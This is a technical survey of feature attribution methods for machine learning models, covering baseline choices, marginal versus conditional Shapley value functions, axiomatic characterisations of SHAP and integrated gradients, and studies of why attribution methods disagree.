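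## What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

Most models can't run with part of their input missing, so a contribution score depends on what replaces an absent feature. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats this replacement as a setting that the user must choose, and the choice depends on what "missing" means. *GANMEX*, which generates its replacements with a neural network, describes the choice as typically an afterthought.

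### One fixed value

The simplest stand-in for an absent feature is zero, but zero often has no special meaning. In their survey of Shapley algorithms, Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with columns for height, weight and gender. Against an all-zero baseline, a man's gender scores 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1 and the model is changed to match, even though his prediction is the same in both cases.

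Using each column's mean fixes this for linear models. But the mean of a gender column describes someone who is half male and half female, and a nonlinear model's output for such a person may have little meaning.

For images, zero usually means black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients has the same problem as gradient × input: a black pixel always scores zero, even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour. Suppose a model takes the brightness x of a single pixel as input, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and outputs 1 − x. A black pixel produces the highest output, 1, but scores 0 because it is identical to the baseline. With a white baseline, it scores (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1, but then white pixels always score zero.

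Using a blurred copy of the picture as the baseline avoids excluding any one colour, but blurring hardly changes the middle of an evenly coloured area, so the pixels there still get almost no credit. Any single baseline has this problem wherever it matches the input.

It can be useful that features matching the baseline score zero. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest explaining a loan refusal with a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age. The explanation then covers only features the applicant could change.

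### Many baselines

*Expected gradients* use many training examples as baselines, compute integrated gradients from each and average the results. In the one-pixel model, if the baselines' brightness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the black pixel scores ½. But according to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), the method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

Averaging over baselines can also hide opposite results. In the SHAP example, the workshop has one frame and three pairs of wheels today. Integrated gradients give the frames +1 when the baseline is the day with no parts, and −1 when it is the day with two of each. The wheels score 0 both times, so the average is (0, 0), as if neither part mattered. With the same baselines, SHAP gave the frames −0.25 and the wheels +0.25.

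The set of baselines also determines what the scores explain. Chen and colleagues mention using only older men as baselines, to explain why one older man's predicted risk of death differs from that of older men in general. If the baselines are the whole dataset, the comparison is with the average prediction. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out that this average may not match any real case. For example, the workshop averaged one bicycle a day, but it made none on one day and two on the other.

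### Marginal and conditional value functions

A value from another example can clash with the features that remain. If a patient weighs 120 kg and the software fills in someone else's body mass index of 19, the patient would have to be 2.5 metres tall. A generated fill-in avoids this by predicting the absent features from the present ones.

In Shapley methods, this is a choice between two value functions. For a set S of present features,

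marginal: v(S) = E[ f(xS, Xrest) ],

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | XS = xS ],

where E is an average over the data. The marginal version takes the absent features from random examples, whatever the present features are. The conditional version uses only examples in which the present features have the same values as in the input. The two coincide when the features are independent.

They can differ sharply when features are correlated. Suppose the model is f = x1, and x2 is an exact copy of x1 that the model doesn't use. Both have a mean of 0, and the input is (1, 1).

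| Features present | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **(1, 0)** | **(½, ½)** |

The two versions differ only in the row for x2. The marginal version fills in x1 at random, so the average output is 0. The conditional version sets x1 to 1, because x1 must be 1 when x2 is. Whichever feature joins first then gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature half, even though the model never uses x2.

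This also happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. The marginal version gave BMI a score of zero, while the conditional version gave BMI some of the credit and the other features less.

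### Which version is right?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the marginal one as an approximation because it is easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version should be the definition. They reason that a model is a program whose inputs cause its output, so you measure the effect of one input by setting it to a value and leaving the others alone, as in an experiment. Gaining weight changes a person's BMI, but typing a new number into the weight column doesn't change the number in the BMI column. The marginal version imitates this experiment, so Janzing and colleagues object to attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

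Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for the conditional version. The data manifold is the set of inputs that respect the relationships in the data. They think marginal scores depend too much on how a model is written. In the copied-feature example, the models f = x1 and f = x2 give the same output for every real input. Their marginal scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1), while their conditional scores are both (½, ½).

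The difference between marginal and conditional scores matters for audits. Frye and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The networks made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data, but one had a marginal score of zero for sex across the dataset. Their conditional scores were similar. So a marginal score of zero for sex doesn't establish that a model treats men and women alike. Frye and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both warn that people can build models that make harmful decisions but have harmless-looking explanations.

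I find it hard to see these as rival answers to one question.

Janzing and colleagues ask which columns the program reads, while Frye and colleagues ask what information its decisions reflect. In the copied-feature example, "only x1" correctly answers the first question, and "x1 and x2 equally" is a reasonable answer to the second.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* draws the same distinction and tests it on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by their scores and reset them to the average one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was inevitable because in a linear model, a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in output from resetting it to its mean.

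The second task was to find the genes that determine how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. The researchers used real measurements of 1,000 genes but simulated the response from 40 of them, so they knew which genes mattered. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40. The model was a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and the conditional scores shared the credit among the group. Switching to a form of regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes also helped, without any change to the value function.

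Frye and colleagues give further evidence that conditional scores describe the data. They used ten yes/no questions about other drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD, and trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of these questions. The average gain in accuracy from adding each question agreed with the conditional scores of a single model trained on all ten.

### Inputs unlike anything in the data

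The marginal version has a problem even for someone who only wants to explain the program, because mixing values from different examples creates *off-distribution inputs*, which are unlike anything the model saw in training. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third column is always the product of the first two. If the input is (2, 3, 6) and the software replaces the 6 with −1, no real example could match the result. Training never corrected the model's outputs for such rows, so those outputs can be almost anything, but they still count towards the scores.

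A small change to the copied-feature example can make this problem much worse. Let the model be f = x1 + 10·(x1 − x2). Since x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, the second term is always zero, and the model gives the same outputs as f = x1. Yet its marginal scores at (1, 1) are 11 and −10, while the conditional scores are still (½, ½). The marginal scores correctly describe the formula, but a reader would wrongly conclude that two strong influences nearly cancel out on real data.

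Frye and colleagues measured the effect on a task with a known answer. They generated points with 20 features, which were all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. A quarter of the marginal explanations failed to do this when the data had little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. The conditional version made far fewer errors. Filling in a normal point at random mixes zeros with ones, so the marginal calculation was producing outliers. The test favors the conditional version because these outliers were defined by a broken correlation, but detecting broken correlations is a common reason to look for outliers.

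Occlusion and LIME create off-distribution inputs too. Integrated gradients uses evenly darkened pictures, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider more realistic than a mixture of black and original pixels.

### The cost of realistic stand-ins

The conditional version avoids impossible inputs in principle, but it requires estimating which values of the absent features are realistic given the present ones. With n features there are 2^n possible sets of present features, each with its own distribution for the absent features.

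Sundararajan and Najmi show that the obvious method, averaging the model's output over training examples that match the input on the present features, can give every feature the same score, whatever the model does. If every value in a patient's record is unique in the data, matching on any one of them leaves only that patient. The first feature added then gets all the credit, so all the features end up with equal scores. They demonstrated the problem on data from 442 diabetes patients, with a linear model that used only three of ten features. The other seven received non-zero scores, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Accepting approximate matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be, and it isn't clear how to decide that.

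These failures come from one way of estimating the conditional version. Frye and colleagues propose two others. One trains a generative model to fill in the absent features. The other trains a surrogate to predict the original model's output when random features are hidden. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call these the most promising options and say that the surrogate is easier to train and has been more accurate in practice. But nobody knows the true conditional averages except on synthetic data, so it is hard to tell how wrong the estimates are.

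Redundant features would remain a problem even with a better estimate. Suppose f = x1·x2, where the two features are independent with mean 0 and the input is (1, 1). Each feature scores ½. If the table also contains a copy of x2, the conditional scores become ⅔ for x1 and ⅙ for each copy, even though neither the model nor the information has changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different scores, depending on whether they include a column that duplicates a sensitive one. They call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22".

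Some researchers use causal knowledge instead. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), absent features respond to present ones only where there is a real-world causal link. If x1 causes its copy x2, the model f = x1 gets scores of (1, 0), because changing x2 would not affect x1. If x2 causes x1, the scores are (½, ½). If a third factor causes both, the causal scores equal the marginal ones. This is a sensible way to assign credit, but it requires a causal diagram, which Chen and colleagues say is unknown in the vast majority of applications.

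Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" because it intervenes on the program's inputs, but *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) uses the same word for the causal version.

### What to choose

| Purpose | Suitable stand-in | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Debug a model or find which columns it uses | Marginal, with baselines from the data | Impossible combinations of values |
| Explain a decision to the person it affects | Baselines that match the person on what can't change | The choice of comparison can be arbitrary |
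| Check for indirect reliance on a sensitive attribute | Conditional, with the attribute included even if the model doesn't use it | Poor estimates, and credit for unused features |
| Find which measurements predict an outcome | Conditional | Scores depend on which duplicates are in the table |
| Estimate the effect of changing something in the world | Causal | A wrong causal diagram |
| Explain an image classifier | Several baselines, not only black | Blind spots, or too much credit for the background |

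Computing both the marginal and the conditional scores is worthwhile when a table has strongly correlated columns. If the scores agree, the choice between them makes little difference to that explanation. If they don't, scoring the correlated columns together as one feature often helps. In the copied-feature example, the pair scores 1 in both versions, and it still scores 1 for the model whose separate marginal scores were 11 and −10. However, the combined score can't show which of the two columns the program reads.

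## Which axioms do the methods share, and do axioms single out one method?

Two methods can use the same stand-in for absent features and still divide the credit differently. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the frames all the credit for the bicycle, while SHAP gives each part half. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle such cases, because in every test they could think of, a bad result might come from the unnatural altered inputs, the model or the attribution method. They turned to axioms, properties that any acceptable method should have.

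| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) | The parts make one bicycle, so their scores sum to 1 |
| Sensitivity | If the input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output differs too, that feature's score isn't 0 | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises by 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, so x gets some credit |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores 0 | A bell scores 0 in a count of bicycles |
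| Symmetry | Two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline | For x1·x2 at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the scores are equal |
| Linearity | The scores for a·f + b·g are a times those for f plus b times those for g | Averaging two models averages their scores |
| Consistency | If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its score doesn't fall | If spare frames start to count as output too, the frames' score doesn't drop |
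| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input get the same scores | x2 − max(0, x2 − x1) and x1 − max(0, x1 − x2) both equal min(x1, x2), so their scores match |

Sundararajan and colleagues derive sensitivity from completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the derivation holds only for methods that assign zero attribution to features matching the baseline. Otherwise, a method could satisfy completeness by crediting an unchanged feature.

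### Methods against axioms

The entries below are for exact SHAP values with one baseline, LIME with on/off masks, LRP with the ε rule on ReLU networks, and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. For Grad-CAM, the features are cells of the chosen layer.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Dummy | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No: slopes aren't shares of a change | No: 0 when saturated | Yes: the slope is always 0 | Yes: equal slopes |
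| SmoothGrad | No: it averages slopes | No: slopes around a peak can cancel | Yes: every slope is 0 | Yes, apart from sampling noise |
| Integrated gradients | Yes: the terms add up to the total change | Yes: the changed feature takes it all | Yes: the slope is 0 along the path | Yes: equal slopes along the path |
| SHAP | Yes: the steps of each order add up | Yes: the changed feature takes it all | Yes: it adds nothing in any order | Yes: it averages all orders |
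| LIME | No: the fit can miss f at both ends | Yes: the fit recovers the single change | Not always: sampling noise can give it credit | Only without sampling noise |
| Occlusion | No: it can count joint effects twice | Yes: the score is that change | Yes: hiding it has no effect | Yes: hiding either has the same effect |
| LRP | Only without biases, which absorb relevance | No: 0 when saturated | Yes: the slope is 0 | Yes: equal slopes and values |
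| DeepLIFT | Yes: each unit passes on its whole change | Yes: the changed feature takes it all | No: differently built parts may not cancel | No: the network can treat equal features differently |
| Grad-CAM | No: it averages slopes and drops negatives | No: 0 when saturated | No: cells in a map share one weight | Yes: equal cells get equal scores |

| Method | Linearity | Consistency | Implementation invariance |
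|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes: slopes add | No: slopes can fall while on/off outputs stay the same | Yes: it uses only the function's slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Yes: averages of slopes add | No: same reason as for gradients | Yes: it uses only the function's slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Yes: integrals add | No: the score depends on values between off and on | Yes: it uses only the function's slopes |
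| SHAP | Yes: contributions add | Yes: it averages contributions with positive weights | Yes: it uses only outputs |
| LIME | Only without the lasso's selection step | Not always: it depends on the kernel and sample | Yes: it uses only outputs |
| Occlusion | Yes: differences add | Yes: the score is one such contribution | Yes: it uses only outputs |
| LRP | Yes: it equals gradient × input | No: it depends on slopes | Yes: it equals gradient × input |
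| DeepLIFT | Yes: multipliers add at the output | No: rebuilding the network can lower a score | No: it multiplies averages from separate layers |
| Grad-CAM | No: it sets negative totals to 0 | No: it depends on slopes | No: equal functions can have different inner layers |

A small example explains the DeepLIFT entries. For non-negative inputs, ReLU(3·x1 − x2 − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(3·x1 − 1) − x2) always give the same output, which rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1). DeepLIFT's scores are (1.5, −0.5) for the one-layer version and (2, −1) for the two-layer version, while integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both. A network that subtracts the two-layer version from the one-layer version always outputs 0, but DeepLIFT gives its inputs scores of −0.5 and +0.5, which also violates the dummy and symmetry axioms.

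Published lists differ on some of these entries. Sarpong and Commey say DeepLIFT satisfies dummy and symmetry, which the example contradicts. They also say Grad-CAM satisfies linearity, but its final ReLU breaks it. Sundararajan and colleagues say LRP breaks implementation invariance. It can do so with other rules or nonlinearities, but not with the ε rule on a ReLU network.

### Why Shapley's axioms leave only one answer

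In 1953, Shapley proved that for games with a fixed set of players, only one rule satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. The proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, starts with games whose value is 1 if every member of a team T is present and 0 otherwise. A player outside T never changes the value, so by the dummy axiom that player gets 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry and completeness each gets 1/|T|. The bicycle is such a game with a team of two, so each part gets ½.

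Every other game in which the empty team has a value of zero is a weighted sum of these team games, so linearity determines its scores. For example, the game for the review with "awful" and "terrible" equals the game for "awful" plus the game for "terrible" minus the game that requires both words. Each word therefore gets a score of 1 − ½ = ½.

In 1985, Young derived the same rule from completeness, symmetry and a form of consistency, without assuming linearity. Lundberg and Lee use his result to argue that, for a given way of switching features off, only SHAP values satisfy completeness, consistency and *missingness*, which means that a feature absent from the input scores 0.

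The theorem needs Young's symmetry axiom, which Lundberg and Lee treat as redundant. Suppose a method always adds the frames first, then the wheels, and credits each part with what it adds at that point. The frames get 0 and the wheels get 1. The scores always sum to the total change, and each score is a single marginal contribution, so it can't fall if all the feature's contributions rise or stay the same. The method therefore satisfies all three of their properties without giving Shapley values, but adding symmetry rules it out.

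### Repairing the claims for integrated gradients

Shapley's theorem uses only outputs with each feature fully on or fully off. A related theorem for gradual changes comes from cost sharing, the study in economics of how to divide a joint project's cost among participants with different demands. Friedman proved in 2004 that the only methods satisfying completeness, linearity and dummy are path methods, and weighted averages of them, in which every feature moves from its baseline value to its final value without reversing direction. He assumed a zero baseline, smooth costs that never fall when demand rises, and cost shares that are never negative.

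Sundararajan and colleagues applied this theorem to neural networks, then argued that symmetry singles out the straight-line path. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem doesn't apply to neural networks. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so the feature's score must be allowed to be negative. Once negative scores are allowed, paths that double back also satisfy the axioms.

For example, a path to (1, 3) could add the frame, add the wheels, remove the frame, remove the wheels, and then add the frame and then the wheels again. The frame gets 0 − 1 + 0 = −1 and the wheels get 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. No average of steady paths could give the frame −1, because adding parts never reduces the number of bicycles.

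Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. With this axiom, Friedman's result holds for smooth networks. It also holds for ReLU networks if, on almost all the paths in the average, the points where the network isn't differentiable have zero total length. They leave open whether, without the new axiom, a method could satisfy the original axioms and not be an average of paths.

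*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) identifies a separate gap in the symmetry argument. The axiom applies only when two features start at equal values and end at equal values. Lerma and Lucas prove that, in that case, a path that moves both features strictly in one direction must keep them equal all the way.

The symmetry axiom doesn't apply at (1, 3). A method could follow the straight line when both features change by the same amount, and otherwise move the one with the smaller change first. This would satisfy the axiom but give the wheels all the credit for the bicycle. Kapishnikov and colleagues also prove that Guided IG treats symmetric features equally if they stay equal along its path, which needn't be straight.

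Lerma and Lucas also correct the conditions for completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues required the function to be continuous and to have a slope almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions, but it rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas instead require a limit on how steeply the function can change and a well-defined gradient at almost every point of the path. The bicycle example fails the second condition when there are as many frames as pairs of wheels. The straight-line path then lies entirely on the kink of min(x1, x2), so integrated gradients are undefined, even if software returns a number.

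*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closes the symmetry gap with *affine scale invariance*, which requires scores to stay the same when a feature's units change, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. If every feature differs from its baseline, a change of units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. Symmetry then keeps the features equal along the path, so the path is straight, and it stays straight when the units change back. The "smaller change first" method breaks this axiom. If wheels are counted in boxes of six pairs, their change drops from 3 to ½, so the method would change the wheels before the frame and the credit would switch to the frame.

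Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also single out integrated gradients without assuming a single path. One of their lists of axioms includes *proportionality*, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x1 + x2)³ at (1, 3), integrated gradients split the output of 64 into 16 and 48, whereas SHAP splits it into 19 and 45. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom looks more natural for investors sharing a return than for model inputs.

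Another of their results is based on how a method divides credit for a product of features. For x1¹⁰⁰·x2 at (2, 2), integrated gradients give 100/101 of the credit to x1, because it appears 100 times as a factor. SHAP gives each feature half, which they consider naive. But the equal split is also easy to defend, because the output is zero if either feature is zero.

| Result | What it takes as given | Axioms | What remains |
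|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley (1953) | A game | Completeness, symmetry, dummy, linearity | Shapley values |
| Young (1985) | A game | Completeness, symmetry, consistency | Shapley values |
| Lundberg and Lee, corrected | Additive scores and a value function | Completeness, missingness, consistency, symmetry | Shapley values of that function |
| Friedman (2004) | Zero baseline, smooth non-decreasing costs, non-negative shares | Completeness, linearity, dummy | Averages of steady paths |
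| Lundstrom and colleagues | A baseline and a smooth network | Friedman's three and non-decreasing positivity | Averages of steady paths |
| Lundstrom and Razaviyayn | A single steady path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance | Integrated gradients |
| Lundstrom and Razaviyayn | A baseline | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | Integrated gradients |

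### What being the only method means

SHAP and integrated gradients can each be the only method that satisfies a list of axioms because the lists differ. For example, at the input (1, 3), min(x1, x2) and x1·x2/3 both equal 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. SHAP therefore gives (½, ½) for both functions, as consistency requires. Integrated gradients give (1, 0) for the minimum and (½, ½) for the product because they also depend on the functions' behavior when the features are partly present, where the two functions differ.

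The choice between SHAP and integrated gradients depends partly on whether values between the baseline and the input are meaningful. They are for a number of wheels or a drug dose, and a method that ignores them can't account for surplus wheels. A word has no meaningful intermediate values, which is a reason to prefer SHAP for text.

Uniqueness also depends on the value function. When a model ignores an exact copy of a feature it uses, the marginal and conditional value functions give different scores, yet both sets are the unique Shapley values for their value function. The conditional scores give the copy credit because knowing it changes the expected output. This satisfies the dummy axiom as applied to the value function, but not if the axiom is taken to mean that features the model ignores get zero credit. Someone who cites Shapley's theorem to support a SHAP ranking still has to defend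 the choice of value function.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best attribution method exists. They note that in cost sharing no method can have every desirable property.

### Are these the right axioms?

Linearity is hard to justify when the goal is to understand one prediction by one model. It is useful for ensembles, because TreeSHAP can explain each tree separately and add the scores. But rejecting linearity isn't enough to avoid Shapley values, because Young's proof derives them from completeness, symmetry and consistency. A critic also has to reject at least one of those three axioms.

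Completeness is easier to give up. Occlusion gives the frames and the wheels 1 each, which correctly measures the effect of removing either one. The *Banzhaf value* gives equal weight to every set of other players, so in a bicycle that needs three parts, each part gets ¼ and the scores sum to ¾. Neither method is wrong, but their scores aren't shares of a total. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness desirable when the size of the output matters and not just the top label, as in setting an insurance premium. Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that no method can satisfy completeness, linearity and a requirement resembling faithfulness all at once.

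Whether an attribution method should satisfy implementation invariance depends on what the explanation is for. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that if two training runs reach different parameters that compute the same function, the attributions should be the same. This seems right when explaining a refusal to a loan applicant. But an engineer who wants to know how a network reaches its output may care about those differences in parameters, so Grad-CAM's dependence on an inner layer isn't automatically a fault. DeepLIFT's failure to satisfy the axiom is harder to justify, because its scores are supposed to describe the inputs' contributions to the output.

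*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) objects that even exact Shapley values can rank features misleadingly. It calls a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Its value function averages the output over all combinations of values of the absent features, weighting each combination equally.

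One of their classifiers outputs x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 if x1 = 0. At (1, 0, 1), it outputs 0. The values x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 guarantee this output, and no minimal set of feature values that guarantees it includes x3, so x3 is irrelevant. But the Shapley values of x1, x2 and x3 are −¼, −⅜ and +⅛, so x3 still gets some credit.

An irrelevant feature can even get a score larger in magnitude than a relevant one's. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs 4 if x2 = 0 and 0 if x2 = 1. At (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output, so x2 is irrelevant. Learning x1 lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1 if x2 is unknown, but raises it from 0.5 to 1 if x2 is known. These effects cancel, so x1 scores 0, while x2 scores −½. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that yes/no functions with such reversals exist for every number of features from four up. *Explainability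 is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score.

These examples don't contradict Shapley's theorem. In the two-feature model, x2 isn't a dummy, because it changes the output when x1 = 0. The Shapley values divide the difference between the prediction and the average output, 1.5, among the features, whereas relevance depends on which features guarantee the prediction.

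*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers this reply and objects that advocates of Shapley values had promised more than the axiom guarantees. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Many readers would take "influence on the prediction" to mean influence at the input being explained. On that reading the criticism is fair, because the axiom guarantees a score of 0 only for a feature that has no influence at any input.

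It is less clear how often trained models produce such reversals. Huang and Marques-Silva say the problems are not at all uncommon, but their analysis treats all combinations of feature values as equally likely, including ones that real data might never contain. They also found that the rankings from SHAP software almost never matched the exact ones, so the software's output may lack the properties that the theorems guarantee.

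One proposal scores features by listing every minimal set of features that is enough to determine the prediction. This gives irrelevant features a score of 0 but is hard to compute for complex models. If a loan applicant asks which facts were enough for a refusal, even one minimal set answers the question more directly than a SHAP ranking.

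## Why do the methods disagree about the same prediction?

The axioms allow more than one answer, and the methods gave three different answers for the bicycle example, min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0).

| Method | Frames | Wheels | Question that the scores answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | How much output would disappear without this part? |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does this part add on average when the other is present half the time? |
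| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | What is this part's share of the total, averaged over the orders of joining? |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | How fast would the output rise with slightly more of this part? |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | How much of the rise came from this part as both grew steadily from zero? |

Each row is correct for its question. Someone deciding what to buy next needs the gradient, and someone insuring the workshop against theft needs occlusion. Deciding what the scores are for also settles the choice between SHAP and integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues called "somewhat subjective".

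Two methods that give the same scores may still be measuring different things. LIME and SHAP agree in this example, but they differ when the model needs three parts to recognize a bicycle. The gradient and integrated gradients differ when the model's output levels off.

### Eight methods as one kind of fit

LIME fits a simple model to f near the input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that seven other methods do something similar. Each looks for the linear model g that minimises

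E[ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ],

where ξ is a random change to the input x, E is the average over these changes, and ℓ measures how far g is from f on the changed input. The distribution of ξ defines a *neighbourhood*, the set of inputs on which g should imitate f. The eight methods differ only in their neighbourhoods and in whether ℓ compares outputs or slopes.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
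|---|---|---|
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | The input plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| Gradient | The same, with the noise shrinking to zero | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | The input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | The input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | On/off masks, weighted by its kernel | Outputs |
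| KernelSHAP | On/off masks, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature | Outputs |

Slope-matching methods such as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients can also be seen as fitting a linear model. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so its best match to a varying set of slopes, in squared error, is their average, which is what both methods compute.

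In the bicycle example, the output equals the number of frames at every input close to (1, 3) and along the straight line from the baseline, so g = x1 fits perfectly at those inputs. But it predicts one bicycle from a frame without wheels, and five bicycles from five frames and three pairs of wheels. SHAP's fit is correct for the full set of parts but predicts half a bicycle from the frame alone.

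Han and colleagues generalise this in a "no free lunch" theorem. For each simple model, take its largest error over all possible inputs, and let d be the smallest of these errors. However well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. This is because every explanation is off by at least d at some input, so its largest error is at least d in any neighbourhood containing that input. If f is itself linear, d is zero and one explanation can fit everywhere.

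The theorem rules out a method that is best for every purpose, but one method can still be better than another for a particular purpose, since the neighbourhood where its explanation fails may contain only inputs that nobody cares about.

Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods with a test called *model recovery*. A method passes if it returns the model f exactly whenever f is as simple as its explanation g. The test favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion for binary ones. Masks compare only two values of a feature, so they can miss how the output changes between them when the feature is continuous. For example, sin(x) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = π, so a mask-based method that compares those points gives x a score of zero, even though the function rises to 1 in between. None of the eight methods passes for features with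 several discrete values, such as blood groups.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input fail the test on continuous data, because on a linear model they return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues suggest dropping the multiplication. But the multiplication turns a slope into a contribution, and dropping it would reverse the ranking in the earlier investment example. The test suits someone who wants coefficients. It also shows that, even on a linear model, methods are guaranteed to agree only if they return the same kind of number.

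Han and colleagues found the same split in an experiment on a network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. They altered the features each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction if the method is good. When they set those features to zero, integrated gradients, gradient × input and the mask-based methods did best. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

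Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT fall outside this framework, and their dependence on a network's inner layers gives them further ways to disagree with other methods.

### Measuring disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at three companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought it pointless to compare raw scores across methods, and instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

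The researchers based six measures on these habits. Suppose one explanation of a loan decision gives income −0.6, debts +0.4, age +0.2 and savings −0.1, while another gives debts +0.5, income −0.3, savings −0.2 and age −0.1. The first four measures below use the top two features by size, and the other two use all four features.

| Measure | What it calculates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that are in both lists | 2 of 2 |
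| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 0 of 2 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | 2 of 2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 of 2 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 4 of 6 |

They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets.

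| Data | Features | Models |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 4,937 defendants | 7 columns | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees |
| German Credit, 1,000 loan applicants | 20 columns | The same four types |
| AG News, 127,600 sentences | About 44 words per text | LSTM, an older type of language network |
| ImageNet, with 1,449 test pictures from PASCAL VOC | Pixels or marked-out segments | ResNet-18 |

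For the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Sampling noise is an unlikely cause because KernelSHAP used all 128 masks, which makes its Shapley values exact, and the researchers increased the other methods' sample sizes until the scores stopped changing noticeably.

Among the gradient-based methods, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions, the same division that appears in model recovery. Part of the measured disagreement therefore comes from comparing numbers with different meanings, and would remain even if the model were linear.

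Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, and at least as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression. On the news texts, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. The gradient and gradient × input, one of the closer pairs, shared 61% of those words. On pictures, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had one of 0.001.

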